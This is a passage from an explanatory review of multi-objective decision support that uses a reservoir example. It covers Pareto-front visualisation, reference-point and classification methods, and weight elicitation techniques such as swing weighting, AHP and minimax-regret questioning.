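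Parallel coordinates put the axes side by side and draw each policy as a line across them. For the reservoir, A's line falls from 10 on power to 1 on irrigation, while D's climbs from 2 to 9. Lines that cross mark a trade-off. E's line stays below C's on both axes, which shows that C dominates E. The chart can include any number of objectives, but it quickly becomes crowded as policies are added. With two objectives, every pair of policies on the front crosses once, so four policies make six crossings and 200 would make 19,900. Osika and colleagues drew a four-objective version of the Nile problem this way and found the chart cluttered. Parallel coordinates also show conflicts directly only between neighbouring axes, so the order of the axes matters.

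*Visualisation of Pareto Front Approximation* (2019) describes several other formats. A bubble chart extends a three-dimensional scatter plot to at most five objectives. A heat map shows each score as a colour, usually brighter for better scores. A radar chart is a parallel-coordinates plot with the axes arranged as spokes.

A decision map shows three objectives at once. Two form the axes, and the software colours the region of scores that remains achievable when the third has to meet some minimum. A stricter minimum can only shrink the region, so the borders for successive minimums never cross and look like contour lines on a topographical map. Sliders set the minimums for a fourth and fifth objective, and the map redraws as they move. The technique can handle about eight objectives, but five would then be on sliders, and the viewer would have to remember how the map looked at other settings.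 It also needs many solutions, since four policies would give only a few coarse steps.

In studies, the type of chart has mattered more when people judge distances between data points than when they choose among options. *Visualization Psychology for Eye Tracking Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment on judging distances in which scatter plots worked well in two dimensions, but people did significantly better with parallel coordinates when the number of dimensions rose, up to eight. Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic (2018), in *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, had people choose holiday packages and checked whether each choice fitted the preferences the person had reported. Parallel coordinates, scatter-plot matrices and tables performed about equally, except that people decided faster with tables.

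*Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) compared scatter-plot matrices, parallel coordinates, heat maps and radar charts. No chart led to much more accurate decisions than the others, but people were faster with heat maps. The results suggest that people consider only a limited number of dimensions, however many the chart displays. People who often used charts did better, so training may help. A team preparing a display for the water authority could reasonably start with a coloured table and focus on reducing the number of rows and columns.

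### Filtering and clustering

The quickest way to remove rows is to filter them by setting a minimum on an objective and hiding every policy that falls short. The danger is that the filter also hides policies that only just miss the minimum. If the authority asks for at least 5.5 on irrigation, the filter hides B, which scores 5, and the authority never learns that accepting half a point less than its minimum would have given it three more points of power than C offers.

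Clustering puts policies with similar value vectors into groups, so that a person can look at one representative of each group and then open the most promising one. But it can hide the policy that the person would prefer. B and C are the closest pair on the reservoir's front, so a program forming three groups would put them together. If it showed B as the representative, an authority that likes C best would have to open the group to find it. Similar scores can also come from quite different plans, such as releasing water in spring or in autumn. To address this, Osika and colleagues describe a method that looks for groups whose plans are similar in both scores and design. It treats the conflict between these two goals as a separate multi-objective problem.

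Other methods extract rules from the set. A decision tree, for example, can use a few yes-or-no tests on the plans' features to separate the solutions a person likes from those they dislike. Osika and colleagues find that these methods are poorly connected to the charts. Existing tools let people select and hide solutions but don't suggest where to look, and a group selected in one chart is often hard to find in the next. Most tools also assume an expert user, but the decision maker may be a city council.

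### Stating a wish instead of a weight

A decision maker can state the scores they would like instead of searching the set, and the software then finds the policy that comes closest. The desired scores are called aspiration levels, and together they form a reference point. Wierzbicki's *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (1980) built on the idea that people in organisations work towards aspiration levels.

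The outcome closest to the wish can be worse than another available outcome. Goal programming, an older method, minimises the distance between the wish and the outcome. If the authority wishes for (4, 6), which is exactly what E delivers, the distance is zero and the method returns E, even though C is better on both objectives. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, replaces "coming close" with "coming close or better". If the wish is out of reach, the software finds an outcome that falls short as evenly as possible. If the wish is just attainable, the software returns it, and if there is room to spare, the software improves on it. Wierzbicki compares the software to a perfect staff that keeps improving the plan after meeting the boss's target, when a real staff might stop.

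An achievement function does this. A common form, with $\mathbf{r}$ as the wish, is

$$s(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}, \mathbf{r}) = \min_i \frac{V_i^{\pi} - r_i}{\sigma_i} + \rho \sum_i \frac{V_i^{\pi} - r_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Each fraction is the gap between what the policy delivers and what the decision maker wished for, divided by a scale $\sigma_i$ that makes the objectives comparable. The first term is the worst gap. The second is the sum of all the gaps multiplied by a small positive number $\rho$, such as 0.01. The software picks the policy with the highest $s$. On the reservoir's front, power and irrigation both span 8 points (from 2 to 10 and from 1 to 9), so both scales can be 1.

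| Policy | Gaps from (5, 7) | Worst gap | Gaps from (7, 7) | Worst gap | Sum of gaps from (7, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10, 1) | 5, −6 | −6 | 3, −6 | −6 | −3 |
| B (8, 5) | 3, −2 | −2 | 1, −2 | −2 | −1 |
| C (5, 6.5) | 0, −0.5 | −0.5 | −2, −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| D (2, 9) | −3, 2 | −3 | −5, 2 | −5 | −3 |
| E (4, 6) | −1, −1 | −1 | −3, −1 | −3 | −4 |

The wish (5, 7) selects C, which no weighted sum can do. Wierzbicki gives this as a main advantage of the approach: apart from solutions with extreme trade-offs, a suitable wish can reach any solution on the front, including those in its dents. The value of $s$, about −0.5, also tells the authority that it asked for slightly too much. (An authority willing to toss a coin between B and D would get its wish.)

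With the wish (7, 7), B and C tie with a worst gap of −2. When $\rho$ is 0.01, adding the weighted sum of gaps puts B ahead, at −2.01 to C's −2.025. This second term also prevents a dominated policy from tying with one that dominates it. If a sixth policy scored (5, 6), its worst gap from (7, 7) would also be −2, and the first term alone would rank it equal to C, which dominates it. But $\rho$ has to stay small. For the wish (5, 7), any value above 1 would put B ahead of C, because the function would then behave too much like a weighted sum.

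The achievement function differs from the authority's utility function. An authority that multiplies power by the square of irrigation prefers C to B, yet the software returns B when the authority wishes for (7, 7). Wierzbicki thinks software should follow simple instructions and not try to outguess its user by modelling their preferences. So one wish is rarely enough, and the method depends on the person looking at the answer and wishing again.

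*Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev, 2016) sets out the usual steps. The software first shows the best and worst values of each objective on the front, then a compromise to start from. The decision maker states a preference, looks at one or more new solutions, keeps the best so far, and either stops or states another preference. The authority would see that the objectives range from 2 to 10 and from 1 to 9. Asking for the best of both, (10, 9), gives B as the starting point. The authority then tries (5, 7) and gets C, tries (7, 7) and gets B again, and begins to suspect that there is no solution between them. Miettinen and colleagues call this the learning phase. They expect a decision phase to follow, in which the person chooses a solution from the region they have come to prefer.

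### Saying what may get worse

A wish list lets people ask for everything at once. NIMBUS, another interactive method, makes them name a sacrifice. It shows one solution and asks the decision maker to put each objective into one of five classes. As DESDEO's *Classification in NIMBUS*, a guide to one software version, explains, the value of an objective may

- improve as far as possible,
- improve until it reaches a stated level,
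- stay as it is,
- get worse, but only to a stated limit, or
- change freely.

At least one objective has to go into the first two classes and at least one into the last two. On a Pareto front, no objective can improve unless another gets worse, so the software rejects a request that doesn't allow any objective to get worse.

Suppose the authority is looking at B and asks for irrigation to improve as far as possible, letting power fall no lower than 5. The answer is C. If it lets power fall to 2, the answer is D. In DESDEO's version, the current solution appears as a parallel-coordinates chart, and clicking above or below the current value on an axis sets that objective's class and limit. According to the NIMBUS homepage, the system can turn one classification into up to four different optimisation problems, and it shows only the solutions that differ.

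Miettinen and colleagues note that a classification can always be turned into a reference point, but not the reverse. The request for more irrigation with power no lower than 5 becomes the reference point (5, 9), which also selects C. Unlike a reference point, a classification records how the person feels about the solution on the screen. That seems an advantage for a committee, because its members can argue about how far power may fall, but would find a weight of 0.6 hard to relate to anything they know.

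### Soft and hard bounds

The filter that hid B treated 5.5 on irrigation as an absolute limit. People often have two levels in mind, the one they hope for and the worst they will accept. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Active-MoSH that lets people state both. The paper's main example is brachytherapy, in which doctors treat cervical cancer with a radiation source placed inside the body. A doctor might hope to cover more than 95% of the tumour (the soft bound) and refuse any plan below 90% (the hard bound). For the bladder, the doctor might hope for a dose under 513 centigrays and refuse anything above 601.

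The program shows a few plans that fit the bounds, and the doctor replies by moving one bound. Chen and colleagues allow only one change per round to avoid overloading the doctor. The program treats each stated bound as an imprecise indication of what the doctor wants and updates its estimate of the ideal bounds. It also updates its estimate of the doctor's weights by assuming that the plans nearest to the new bound now interest the doctor most. That assumption could be wrong, for instance if the doctor moves a bound just to see what happens.

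For the next round, the program generates many candidates that would score well under the weights and bounds still plausible at that point. It then picks a few to show, so that at least one should be nearly as good as the best candidate, whatever the true weights are.

A separate part of the program looks for near misses. It relaxes one hard bound slightly and checks whether another objective could improve much. With a hard bound of 5.5 on irrigation, the authority would choose between C and D. Relaxing the bound by half a point brings back B, with its three extra points of power, and the program would point this out. People are often willing to relax bounds they called non-negotiable once they see what they would give up by keeping them. Chen and colleagues, for example, describe doctors lowering their minimum tumour coverage when every plan that meets it endangers the bladder.

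In the brachytherapy test, one expert planned treatments for three past patients, with six objectives (the tumour dose and the doses to five healthy regions). The expert had 30 minutes to match the plan that doctors had approved. The score averaged the six objectives relative to the approved plan, so 1 means as good on average. The expert scored 1.11 with Active-MoSH, 0.82 when ranking all the plans on the screen, and 0.80 both when ranking the top few and when comparing pairs. For one patient, the approved plan covered 95.6% of the tumour with a bladder dose of 457.8 centigrays. The expert found a plan with 96.0% coverage and a dose of 436.2 centigrays by setting bounds, but the best plan found through pairwise comparisons had 89.0% coverage and a dose of 556.3 centigrays.

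These differences are large. With six objectives, an expert could plausibly convey more by setting a bound on the bladder dose than by saying "I prefer plan two". But there was only one expert, and the task was to match a known plan, which probably suits setting targets better than ranking plans.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 21 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, to find AI-generated magazine covers with a requested balance of realism and vivid colour. By the second round, setting bounds had produced better covers than pairwise comparison or full ranking (both at p = 0.05), but not significantly better covers than partial ranking. The covers were scored with a utility function built from soft and hard bounds, which may favour the method. The search for near misses seems to have helped people stop. On a scale where 1 means stopping as soon as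 a good cover appeared, participants averaged 0.80 with the search and 0.62 without it.

### Picking a path for a robot

A decision maker can also steer by adjusting the mix of objectives by hand and watching the plan change. *Design and Evaluation of Adverb Palette* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2017) describes four interfaces for choosing a robot's route across a map. The objectives are to travel quickly, stay out of enemies' sight and keep clear of obstacles. Three of the interfaces use a precomputed Pareto set. In the palette, the user mixes coloured dabs like paint, with one colour for each objective. The second interface has three sliders that always add up to 100, so raising one lowers the others. In the prism, the user moves the mouse over a triangle whose corners represent the three objectives. All three highlight the matching route on the map, so users see the plan and not just its scores.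 In the fourth interface, the user draws a route through waypoints.

The software treats the slider settings as a direction, although they look like weights. It rescales every objective to run from 0 to 1 across the set, then picks the route whose scores point most nearly in that direction. For the reservoir, setting the sliders to 33 for power and 67 for irrigation selects C, whereas a weighted sum with the same numbers selects D.

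Twenty-four people, all but one of them university students, watched a 19-minute tutorial and then used every interface on easy and hard maps. Each task came with a written command, such as one telling the robot to take a quick and safe path. Shaikh and Goodrich measured accuracy as the similarity between the trade-off in the command and the one the person selected. The palette, sliders and prism were all at least 90% accurate, with no significant differences among them. Drawing waypoints was less accurate. People took longer with the prism than with the palette or the sliders and reported a higher workload. Shaikh and Goodrich suspect that people could not tell where in the prism to click. People found the palette easiest to use.

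So ordinary people can use such controls to express a trade-off with little training, at least for three objectives, the most the prism can hold. But the participants were carrying out somebody else's wish, which the experimenters had already turned into numbers, so the study doesn't show whether people can find the trade-off they themselves want.

Matching by direction also has a flaw, which Shaikh and Goodrich later described in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent*. If the enemies move away while the robot is driving, its route becomes stealthier than the user asked for. The route's scores then point in a different direction, so the software reports a mismatch even though the route has only improved. Their replacement measures how far the user's request has to be relaxed before a route satisfies it, which is close to the worst gap in the reference-point method.

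In a test of the new measure, 47 people each ranked four routes on each of nine maps. Their average ranks correlated strongly with the measure's ranks (0.91), and individual rankings somewhat less (0.71 on average). This mildly supports the idea that people judge a plan by how far it falls short of a wish. However, five of the nine commands named only one objective, so ranking those routes involved no trade-off, and the old measure would have given the same ranks as the new one on eight of the nine maps.

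### Explaining a plan by its alternatives

A decision maker may also start from a single recommended plan and want to know whether to accept it. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a planner that explains its recommendation by comparing it with the alternatives it rejected. A template sets out how much an alternative would improve some objectives and worsen others, and states that, by the planner's assessment, the gain is not worth the loss. If the planner recommends B for the reservoir, the explanation could be that C would increase irrigation by 1.5 points but reduce power by 3 points.

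To find the alternatives, the planner takes each objective in turn, requires it to improve by some minimum amount, and solves the problem again with the original weights on the other objectives. Starting from B, a minimum gain of 1 on irrigation gives C and a minimum gain of 2 gives D. The constraint lets the method find C, which a weighted sum would miss. If the minimum gain is too small, the alternatives barely differ from the recommendation.

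Sukkerd and colleagues also adapt the wording to the kind of objective. The explanation gives collisions as an expected count and travel time in minutes. Intrusiveness (how much the robot disturbs people in the building) has no natural unit, so the explanation gives the number of places where the robot would be somewhat or very intrusive. The water authority's irrigation score of 6.5 also lacks a natural unit, and farmers would probably learn more from the number of weeks their canals run low.

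The experiment used 99 people recruited online. Each received a list of prices, such as a dollar for every second of travel time, and judged, for each of three maps, whether the robot's route was the best available at those prices. Half the routes were the best available. Everyone saw the route and its scores, and 50 participants also got explanations with one to three alternatives.

With explanations, the odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The fitted model implies that a typical participant's chance of being right rose from about 68% to 89% when the recommended route was the best one, and from about 44% to 75% when it was not. Confidence also rose, by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. Without an explanation, people missed a bad recommendation more often than they caught it, but were about as confident as when the recommendation was good.

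The alternatives probably helped more than the wording did. Nobody can tell from one plan's scores whether a better plan exists, but a participant who sees the alternatives and has a price list can add up the costs. A real decision maker has no price list, but the finding is still useful for anyone presenting a recommendation to a council, because two or three well-chosen alternatives take little work to add and seem to make a bad recommendation much easier to catch.

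### Browsing compared with answering questions

Browsing makes fewer assumptions than questioning. An authority can pick C from a table of four policies, while a planner that assumes linear utility can miss it. People also learn what is possible as they browse. Miettinen and colleagues think interactive methods should aim for psychological convergence, where the person becomes convinced that they have found what they want, more than for mathematical convergence. In the magazine-cover study, people rated bounds as better than pairwise comparisons for expressing their preferences, by 4.25 to 3.20 out of 5, but also as more work, by 3.75 to 2.75.

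A person who browses may also stop for bad reasons, such as fatigue, which Miettinen and colleagues list as one of the usual ways a session ends. The first solution shown may anchor the wishes that follow. These methods are also hard to test without people, because a simulated decision maker's known utility function determines which of two policies it prefers but not which wish it should state next.

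More freedom to explore does not always help either. In *Human Interpretation of Trade-Off Diagrams in Multi-Objective Problems*, Oprean, Spence and colleagues asked 142 people to decide how much waste a factory may discharge into a lake. One group moved sliders for the discharge and saw a trade-off diagram update, while the other saw six fixed examples. Each person's score was the share of random strategies that lay further from the Pareto front than their choice, so guessing would average about 0.5.

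| Objectives (two sliders) | Live diagram | Fixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Two | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Three | 0.43 | 0.57 |

With three objectives, the people who could explore freely did slightly worse than guessing. Oprean and colleagues speculate that the fixed examples forced people to work out how the lake behaves, or gave them a good strategy to copy. In a version of the three-objective task with a third slider, display type made no significant difference.

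These participants had to find the front themselves, whereas a planner that produces a finished set has already found it. The water authority should therefore browse policies on the front rather than experiment with gate openings. It still has to compare those policies, which Osika and colleagues say can be overwhelming with as few as three or four objectives. Software can use some information about the person's preferences to offer a short menu instead of the full set, but the person has to answer questions to provide that information.

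## Finding the weights by asking

If the authority's utility is linear, its weight on power determines which reservoir policy is best. A is best if the weight is above 2/3, D if it is below 0.4, and B if it is in between. Whether the utility is linear needs a separate check. The planner can ask for the weight more or less directly, or show the authority pairs of policies and infer the weight from its choices.

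### A weight is an exchange rate

Asking the authority how important each objective is does not settle the weights, because they also depend on how each objective is scored. Suppose the authority replies that power matters more than irrigation, say 60 to 40. With the scores used so far, a weight of 0.6 on power means that one point of power is worth 1.5 points of irrigation. If an engineer rescored irrigation from 0 to 100, each new point would be worth a tenth of an old one, and the same preferences would need a weight of about 0.94 on power.

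Analysts often rescale every objective so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. A weight then refers to the whole distance from worst to best, called the range. If $w_i$ is the weight on one original point of objective $i$ and $r_i$ is its range in points, the weight on the rescaled objective has to be

$$k_i = \frac{w_i r_i}{\sum_j w_j r_j}.$$

The wider an objective's range, the larger its weight should be. Someone asked only how important an objective is has to guess the range, and may have quite a different range in mind from the analyst.

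*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a buyer choosing among three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. On each criterion, the worst of the three cars scores 0 and the best scores 10, so the cheapest (a Cavalier) gets 10 for price and the most expensive (an Accord) gets 0. The Cavalier beats the Accord by 7 points to 3, although the Accord is better on everything else and costs only $200 more. When the buyer called price important, they were probably thinking of differences of thousands of dollars.

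### Three ways to ask directly

In swing weighting, the analyst asks about improvements over each objective's full range on the front. The authority imagines a policy with the worst scores on the front, 2 for power and 1 for irrigation, and says which objective it would rather raise to its best value. If it chooses power, the swing in power from 2 to 10 gets a rating of 100, and the authority rates the swing in irrigation from 1 to 9 relative to that. An irrigation rating of 60 gives a weight on power of 100/160 = 0.625, which selects B, and a rating of 40 gives 100/140, or about 0.71, which selects A.

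Both swings cover 8 points, so these are also the weights on the original scores. If the ranges were unequal, the analyst would first divide each rating by its range. The choice switches from A to B at a rating of 50, so an authority torn between 70 and 80 doesn't need to settle on one, because both lead to the same choice.

A trade-off question is about a sacrifice. Starting from B, how much power would the authority give up for one more point of irrigation? If the answer is $t$ points, the two changes are worth the same, so $wt = 1 - w$ and

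$$w = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

B is the best policy for any $t$ between 0.5 and 1.5. An authority that would give up less than half a point should choose A, and one that would give up more than a point and a half should choose D. The ranges don't affect the result, because the question uses actual amounts. The hard part is finding the amount at which the authority is indifferent. Analysts usually narrow it down by asking about a large sacrifice, then a small one, then one in between.

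The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses ratios. The decision maker compares the objectives two at a time and says how many times more important one is than the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose the authority adds flood safety as a third objective. It says that power is 2 times as important as irrigation, irrigation 3 times as important as flood safety, and power 4 times as important as flood safety. These answers don't quite fit together, since 2 × 3 is 6. The method looks for the weights that come closest to fitting all of them. For three objectives, it multiplies each objective's three ratios (including the 1 for its comparison with itself) and takes the cube root:

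- power: $\sqrt[3]{1 \times 2 \times 4} = 2$
- irrigation: $\sqrt[3]{\tfrac12 \times 1 \times 3} \approx 1.14$
- flood safety: $\sqrt[3]{\tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 \times 1} \approx 0.44$

Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. With more objectives, the method takes the weights from the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios and also measures how badly the answers conflict.

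The redundancy is useful, but the questions are again about importance alone. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* notes that in weighted-average methods, including this one, the ranking depends on the scoring scales even when the weights stay the same. The whole-number ratios are also coarse. In the two-objective reservoir problem, a ratio of 1 gives a weight of 0.5 and a ratio of 2 gives 2/3, so an authority whose true weight is 0.6 cannot express it with a whole-number ratio.

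### What people do when the ranges change

Experimenters have given people the same objective with a wide range and then a narrow one to test whether they adjust their weights. They summarise the results with an index that is 1 when people adjust their weights as much as the theory requires and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. In the two experiments of Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the index was 0.12 for direct importance ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions, according to Monat's review. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, by von Nitzsch and Weber, also reported too little adjustment, with an average index of 0.34.

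So the wording of the question matters a great deal, and even the better wordings leave an error. In the car example, Monat calculates the weights for a buyer with an index of 0.62. With those weights the Cavalier still wins, 5.1 to 4.9, but with full adjustment the Accord wins, 8.2 to 1.8.

The same error can change the decision on the reservoir. Suppose the authority's weight on power is 0.45, which gives B the highest score. The government then bans any policy that scores below 5 on irrigation. This removes A, which the authority didn't want anyway. But the remaining policies now span 6 points on power and 4 on irrigation, so the weight on rescaled power should rise to 0.55. If the authority repeats its old 0.45, B scores 0.45 and D scores 0.55, and the planner recommends D instead of B.

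Beattie and Baron, whose 1991 study Monat also reviews, found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. The exception used scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, designed so that nobody could relate the numbers to anything familiar. This suggests that people normally rely on a range they already have in mind, and use the range they are given only when they have no other.

Monat therefore recommends global scales, whose endpoints come from the decision maker's experience rather than the options. Someone choosing among televisions at $5,050 to $5,200 might give 10 points to a price of $4,000 and none to $6,000. The reservoir's original scores are similar, since they stay the same when A is removed. Monat would combine global scales with plain importance ratings, and suspects that swing weighting would count the range twice. That would happen only if the swings in the question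 were shorter than the scales. If both have the same endpoints, the range counts once, and the decision maker doesn't have to guess the range. Asking about swings on a global scale therefore seems safest.

### Splitting an objective in two

Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the objectives. Experiments such as those in Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, suggested that when an analyst splits an objective into more detailed parts, the parts together get more weight than the undivided objective did. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers the explanation that people start by dividing the weight equally among the listed items, then adjust it too little.

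In the reservoir example, an authority that kept equal weights would give power a weight of 0.5 and choose B. If the analyst split irrigation into water for grain and water for orchards, and both had the old irrigation scores, equal weights would give power a weight of only 1/3 and the authority would choose D.

The evidence for individuals is weaker than the group averages suggest. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages over many people tend towards equal weights and do not describe what any one person did. A later experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), found that splitting an objective can lower its weight as well as raise it, so an analyst can't correct for splitting by subtracting a standard amount. It is better to ask for the weights twice, first with the objective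 whole and then with it divided, and have the decision maker explain any difference. This matters especially when a project adds an objective late, as the city in Hayes and colleagues' example did when it found pollution around a school.

### Each answer cuts the set of possible weights

A choice between two policies avoids many of these problems, because the decision maker doesn't have to produce a number. If the authority prefers policy $x$ to policy $y$, its weights must satisfy

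$$\mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{V}^{x} - \mathbf{V}^{y}) \ge 0.$$

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With two objectives, the boundary is a single point. If the decision maker chooses B over D, then $6w - 4(1-w) \ge 0$, so $w$ is at least 0.4.

For three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. *Interactive Resolution of Multiobjective Combinatorial Optimization Problems by Incremental Elicitation* (Benabbou and Perny, 2018) gives an example in which four sites must be linked into a network at the lowest cost, and each possible link has three kinds of cost. The simulated decision maker has hidden weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and first compares a link costing (2, 4, 2) with one costing (4, 1, 3). The first has the lower weighted cost, 2.4 against 3, so the decision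 maker picks it, and the planner discards the part of the triangle in which the second would be cheaper. After one more question, a sizeable piece of the triangle remains, but the same one of the eight possible networks is best everywhere in it, so the planner knows which network to choose.

A question is useful only if the authority's choice could be either option, depending on which of the remaining weights is correct. Asking the authority to choose between C and E rules out no weights, because E is worse on both objectives and the authority will always choose C. Asking about B and D again is equally pointless once the planner knows that the weight is above 0.4.

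### The safest pick while the weights are uncertain

The planner may have to recommend something before it knows the weights, and it also needs to know when to stop asking. Minimax regret serves both purposes. Let $W$ be the set of weights still possible. The maximum regret of a policy is the most that the decision maker could lose by taking it:

$$MR(x; W) = \max_{\mathbf{w} \in W}\ \max_{y}\ \mathbf{w} \cdot (\mathbf{V}^{y} - \mathbf{V}^{x}).$$

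The planner recommends the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. Utility is linear in the weights, so the worst case lies at a corner of $W$. For the reservoir, the corners are the two ends of an interval, which are 0 and 1 at first, then 0.4 and 1 after the authority chooses B over D.

| Policy | Loss at w = 0 | Loss at w = 1 | Worst loss, nothing known | Loss at w = 0.4 | Worst loss after "B over D" |
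|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.3 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Before anything is known about the authority's weights, B is the safest pick, with a worst loss of 4. After the authority chooses B over D, the safest pick is A, with a worst loss of 1.6 against 2 for B. Choosing B over D helps A because it rules out A's worst case, an authority that cares only about irrigation. B's worst case, an authority that cares only about power, is still possible.

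One more comparison, between A and B, shows whether the weight is above or below 2/3. With either answer, the worst loss falls to zero. An authority that would tolerate a loss of 2 points could stop after the first comparison.

The planner chose the first question using a rule called the current solution strategy, which Benabbou and Perny credit to work by Wang, Boutilier and co-authors in the 2000s. Under this rule, the planner asks the decision maker to compare the safest policy with the alternative that causes its worst loss. At the start, B is the safest policy and D causes its worst loss. If the authority had chosen D, the planner would have needed no more questions, since D is best for every weight below 0.4. When A becomes the safest policy, B and D tie for causing its worst loss, and using B rather than D in the next question lets the planner finish at once.

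Benabbou and Perny also explain why the questions must end. Each question compares two policies when either could still be better, and the answer establishes that one of them isn't. There are only finitely many pairs, so the questions eventually run out. In practice, the planner stops when the worst loss falls below a tolerance that the decision maker accepts. This bound needs no assumption about which weights are likely, which is useful when nobody has grounds for one. However, the planner gives up some average performance to protect against weights that may be very unlikely.

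### The Zionts-Wallenius procedure

A decision maker cannot compare every pair of policies when there are too many to list. Zionts and Wallenius (1976), in *An Interactive Programming Method for Solving the Multiple Criteria Problem*, avoided this by asking only about small moves away from one solution. In the basic version, objectives and constraints are linear, so the achievable outcomes form a solid with flat faces, and for any linear utility, some corner is best.

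1. The planner picks any positive weights, for example equal ones, and finds the corner with the highest weighted sum.
2. It looks along the edges to the neighbouring corners and keeps those that could be better under some weights still possible. For each, it works out how much every objective would gain or lose.
3. The decision maker says yes or no to each of these trades.
4. If every answer is no, the current corner is the best solution. Otherwise, the planner turns the answers into inequalities, chooses new weights that satisfy all of them, and goes back to the first step.

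For the reservoir, equal weights lead to B. From B, the authority can move to A, which gains 2 points of power and loses 4 of irrigation, or to D, which gains 4 points of irrigation and loses 6 of power. An authority that puts a weight of 0.6 on power refuses both trades, so B is the answer. An authority with a weight of 0.8 accepts the move to A. The planner then picks a new weight above 2/3 and arrives at A. A's only neighbour is B, so the planner has no more trades to ask about.

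Checking the neighbouring corners is enough because the outcomes form a convex solid and utility is linear. If a better corner existed further away, utility would rise along at least one of the edges leading out of the current corner. Zionts and Wallenius proved that the procedure converges. The outcomes of an MOMDP's policies also form a convex solid when mixing is allowed, so a planner can move from policy to policy in the same way.

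The walk can produce conflicting answers if utility is curved. The authority whose utility is power times the square of irrigation gives B a value of 200. It would accept a quarter of the move towards D, since (6.5, 6) is worth 234, but refuse the whole move, because D is worth only 162. No single weight fits both answers. *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* explains that such conflicts arise because constraints on the weights only approximate a curved utility function, so the planner has to discard some of the constraints. Zionts and Wallenius extended their own method to a class of curved functions in *An Interactive Multiple Objective Linear Programming Method*.

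### Asking in the middle of a search

A route planner searches among an enormous number of possible routes and never lists most of them. Benabbou and Perny (2015), in *Incremental Weight Elicitation for Multiobjective State Space Search*, therefore ask questions during the search. Their method starts from a standard algorithm that extends partial routes one step at a time and discards any that another partial route to the same place Pareto-dominates. They use a sharper test, which discards a partial route if, for every weight still possible, some competitor is better. Among the reservoir policies, C would fail this test because it doesn't rank first under any weight.

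If a partial route fails, every route that continues it fails too, because the continuation adds the same cost to the route and to its competitors. Answers only shrink the set of possible weights, so the search never has to reconsider a discarded route, and each answer leaves less to search.

The experiments compare two strategies for when to ask the decision maker. In the first, the planner asks whenever it cannot determine which partial route to extend, so the decision maker compares estimated costs of routes that may not exist. In the second, the planner asks only when it has found a new complete route, so the decision maker compares actual routes. A third planner, included for comparison, computes the whole Pareto front before asking. All three use the current solution strategy to choose their questions. The results below are averages over 30 runs with simulated decision makers.

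| When the planner asks | 200 places, 2 objectives | 200 places, 5 objectives | 500 places, 3 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| After computing the whole front | 3.7 questions, 0.02 minutes | 23.5 questions, 193 minutes | 11.5 questions, 29 minutes |
| When choosing which route to extend | 6.3 questions, 0.5 minutes | 28.1 questions, 2 minutes | 10.6 questions, 6 minutes |
| When it finds a complete route | 3.5 questions, 3 minutes | 13.1 questions, 603 minutes | 8.3 questions, 154 minutes |

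With two objectives, computing the front first is best, because it takes about a second and requires hardly any more questions than the strategy that asks the fewest. With five, asking early cuts computing time from more than three hours to about two minutes but adds roughly five questions. Waiting for complete routes saves ten questions but takes ten hours, or about 46 minutes of computing per question. That is too long for someone to wait at a screen, but it might suit a committee that meets once a week and can compare one pair of real routes per meeting.

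Benabbou and Perny's 2018 paper applies the idea to the network problem with up to 100 sites and six objectives. The planner adds one link at a time, asking questions until the answers show that the next link is nearly the best available. It divides the total tolerance among the links, so the possible losses can't add up to more than the decision maker accepted. With 100 sites and four objectives, it asked an average of 20.4 questions, or 12.1 when the tolerance was twice as large. With six objectives, the averages were 33 and 25.4. The looser tolerance reduced the number of questions but lengthened the computation (from 12.5 to 19.7 minutes with six objectives), since fewer answers leave more weights to consider.

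### Choosing the pair to show

Toffano, Garraffa and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-objective supplier selection framework based on user-preferences*, tested how much the choice of pair matters. They modelled the problem on a factory deciding which supplier should provide which components. The objectives are cost, lead time, lateness and the suppliers' reputation. The planner finds the best plan at every corner of the set of possible weights. At the start, these are the cheapest plan, the fastest, and so on. It shows the manager the plan with the smallest maximum regret. If the manager isn't satisfied, the planner offers a pair to compare, uses the answer to cut the set of weights, and solves the problem again at the new corners.

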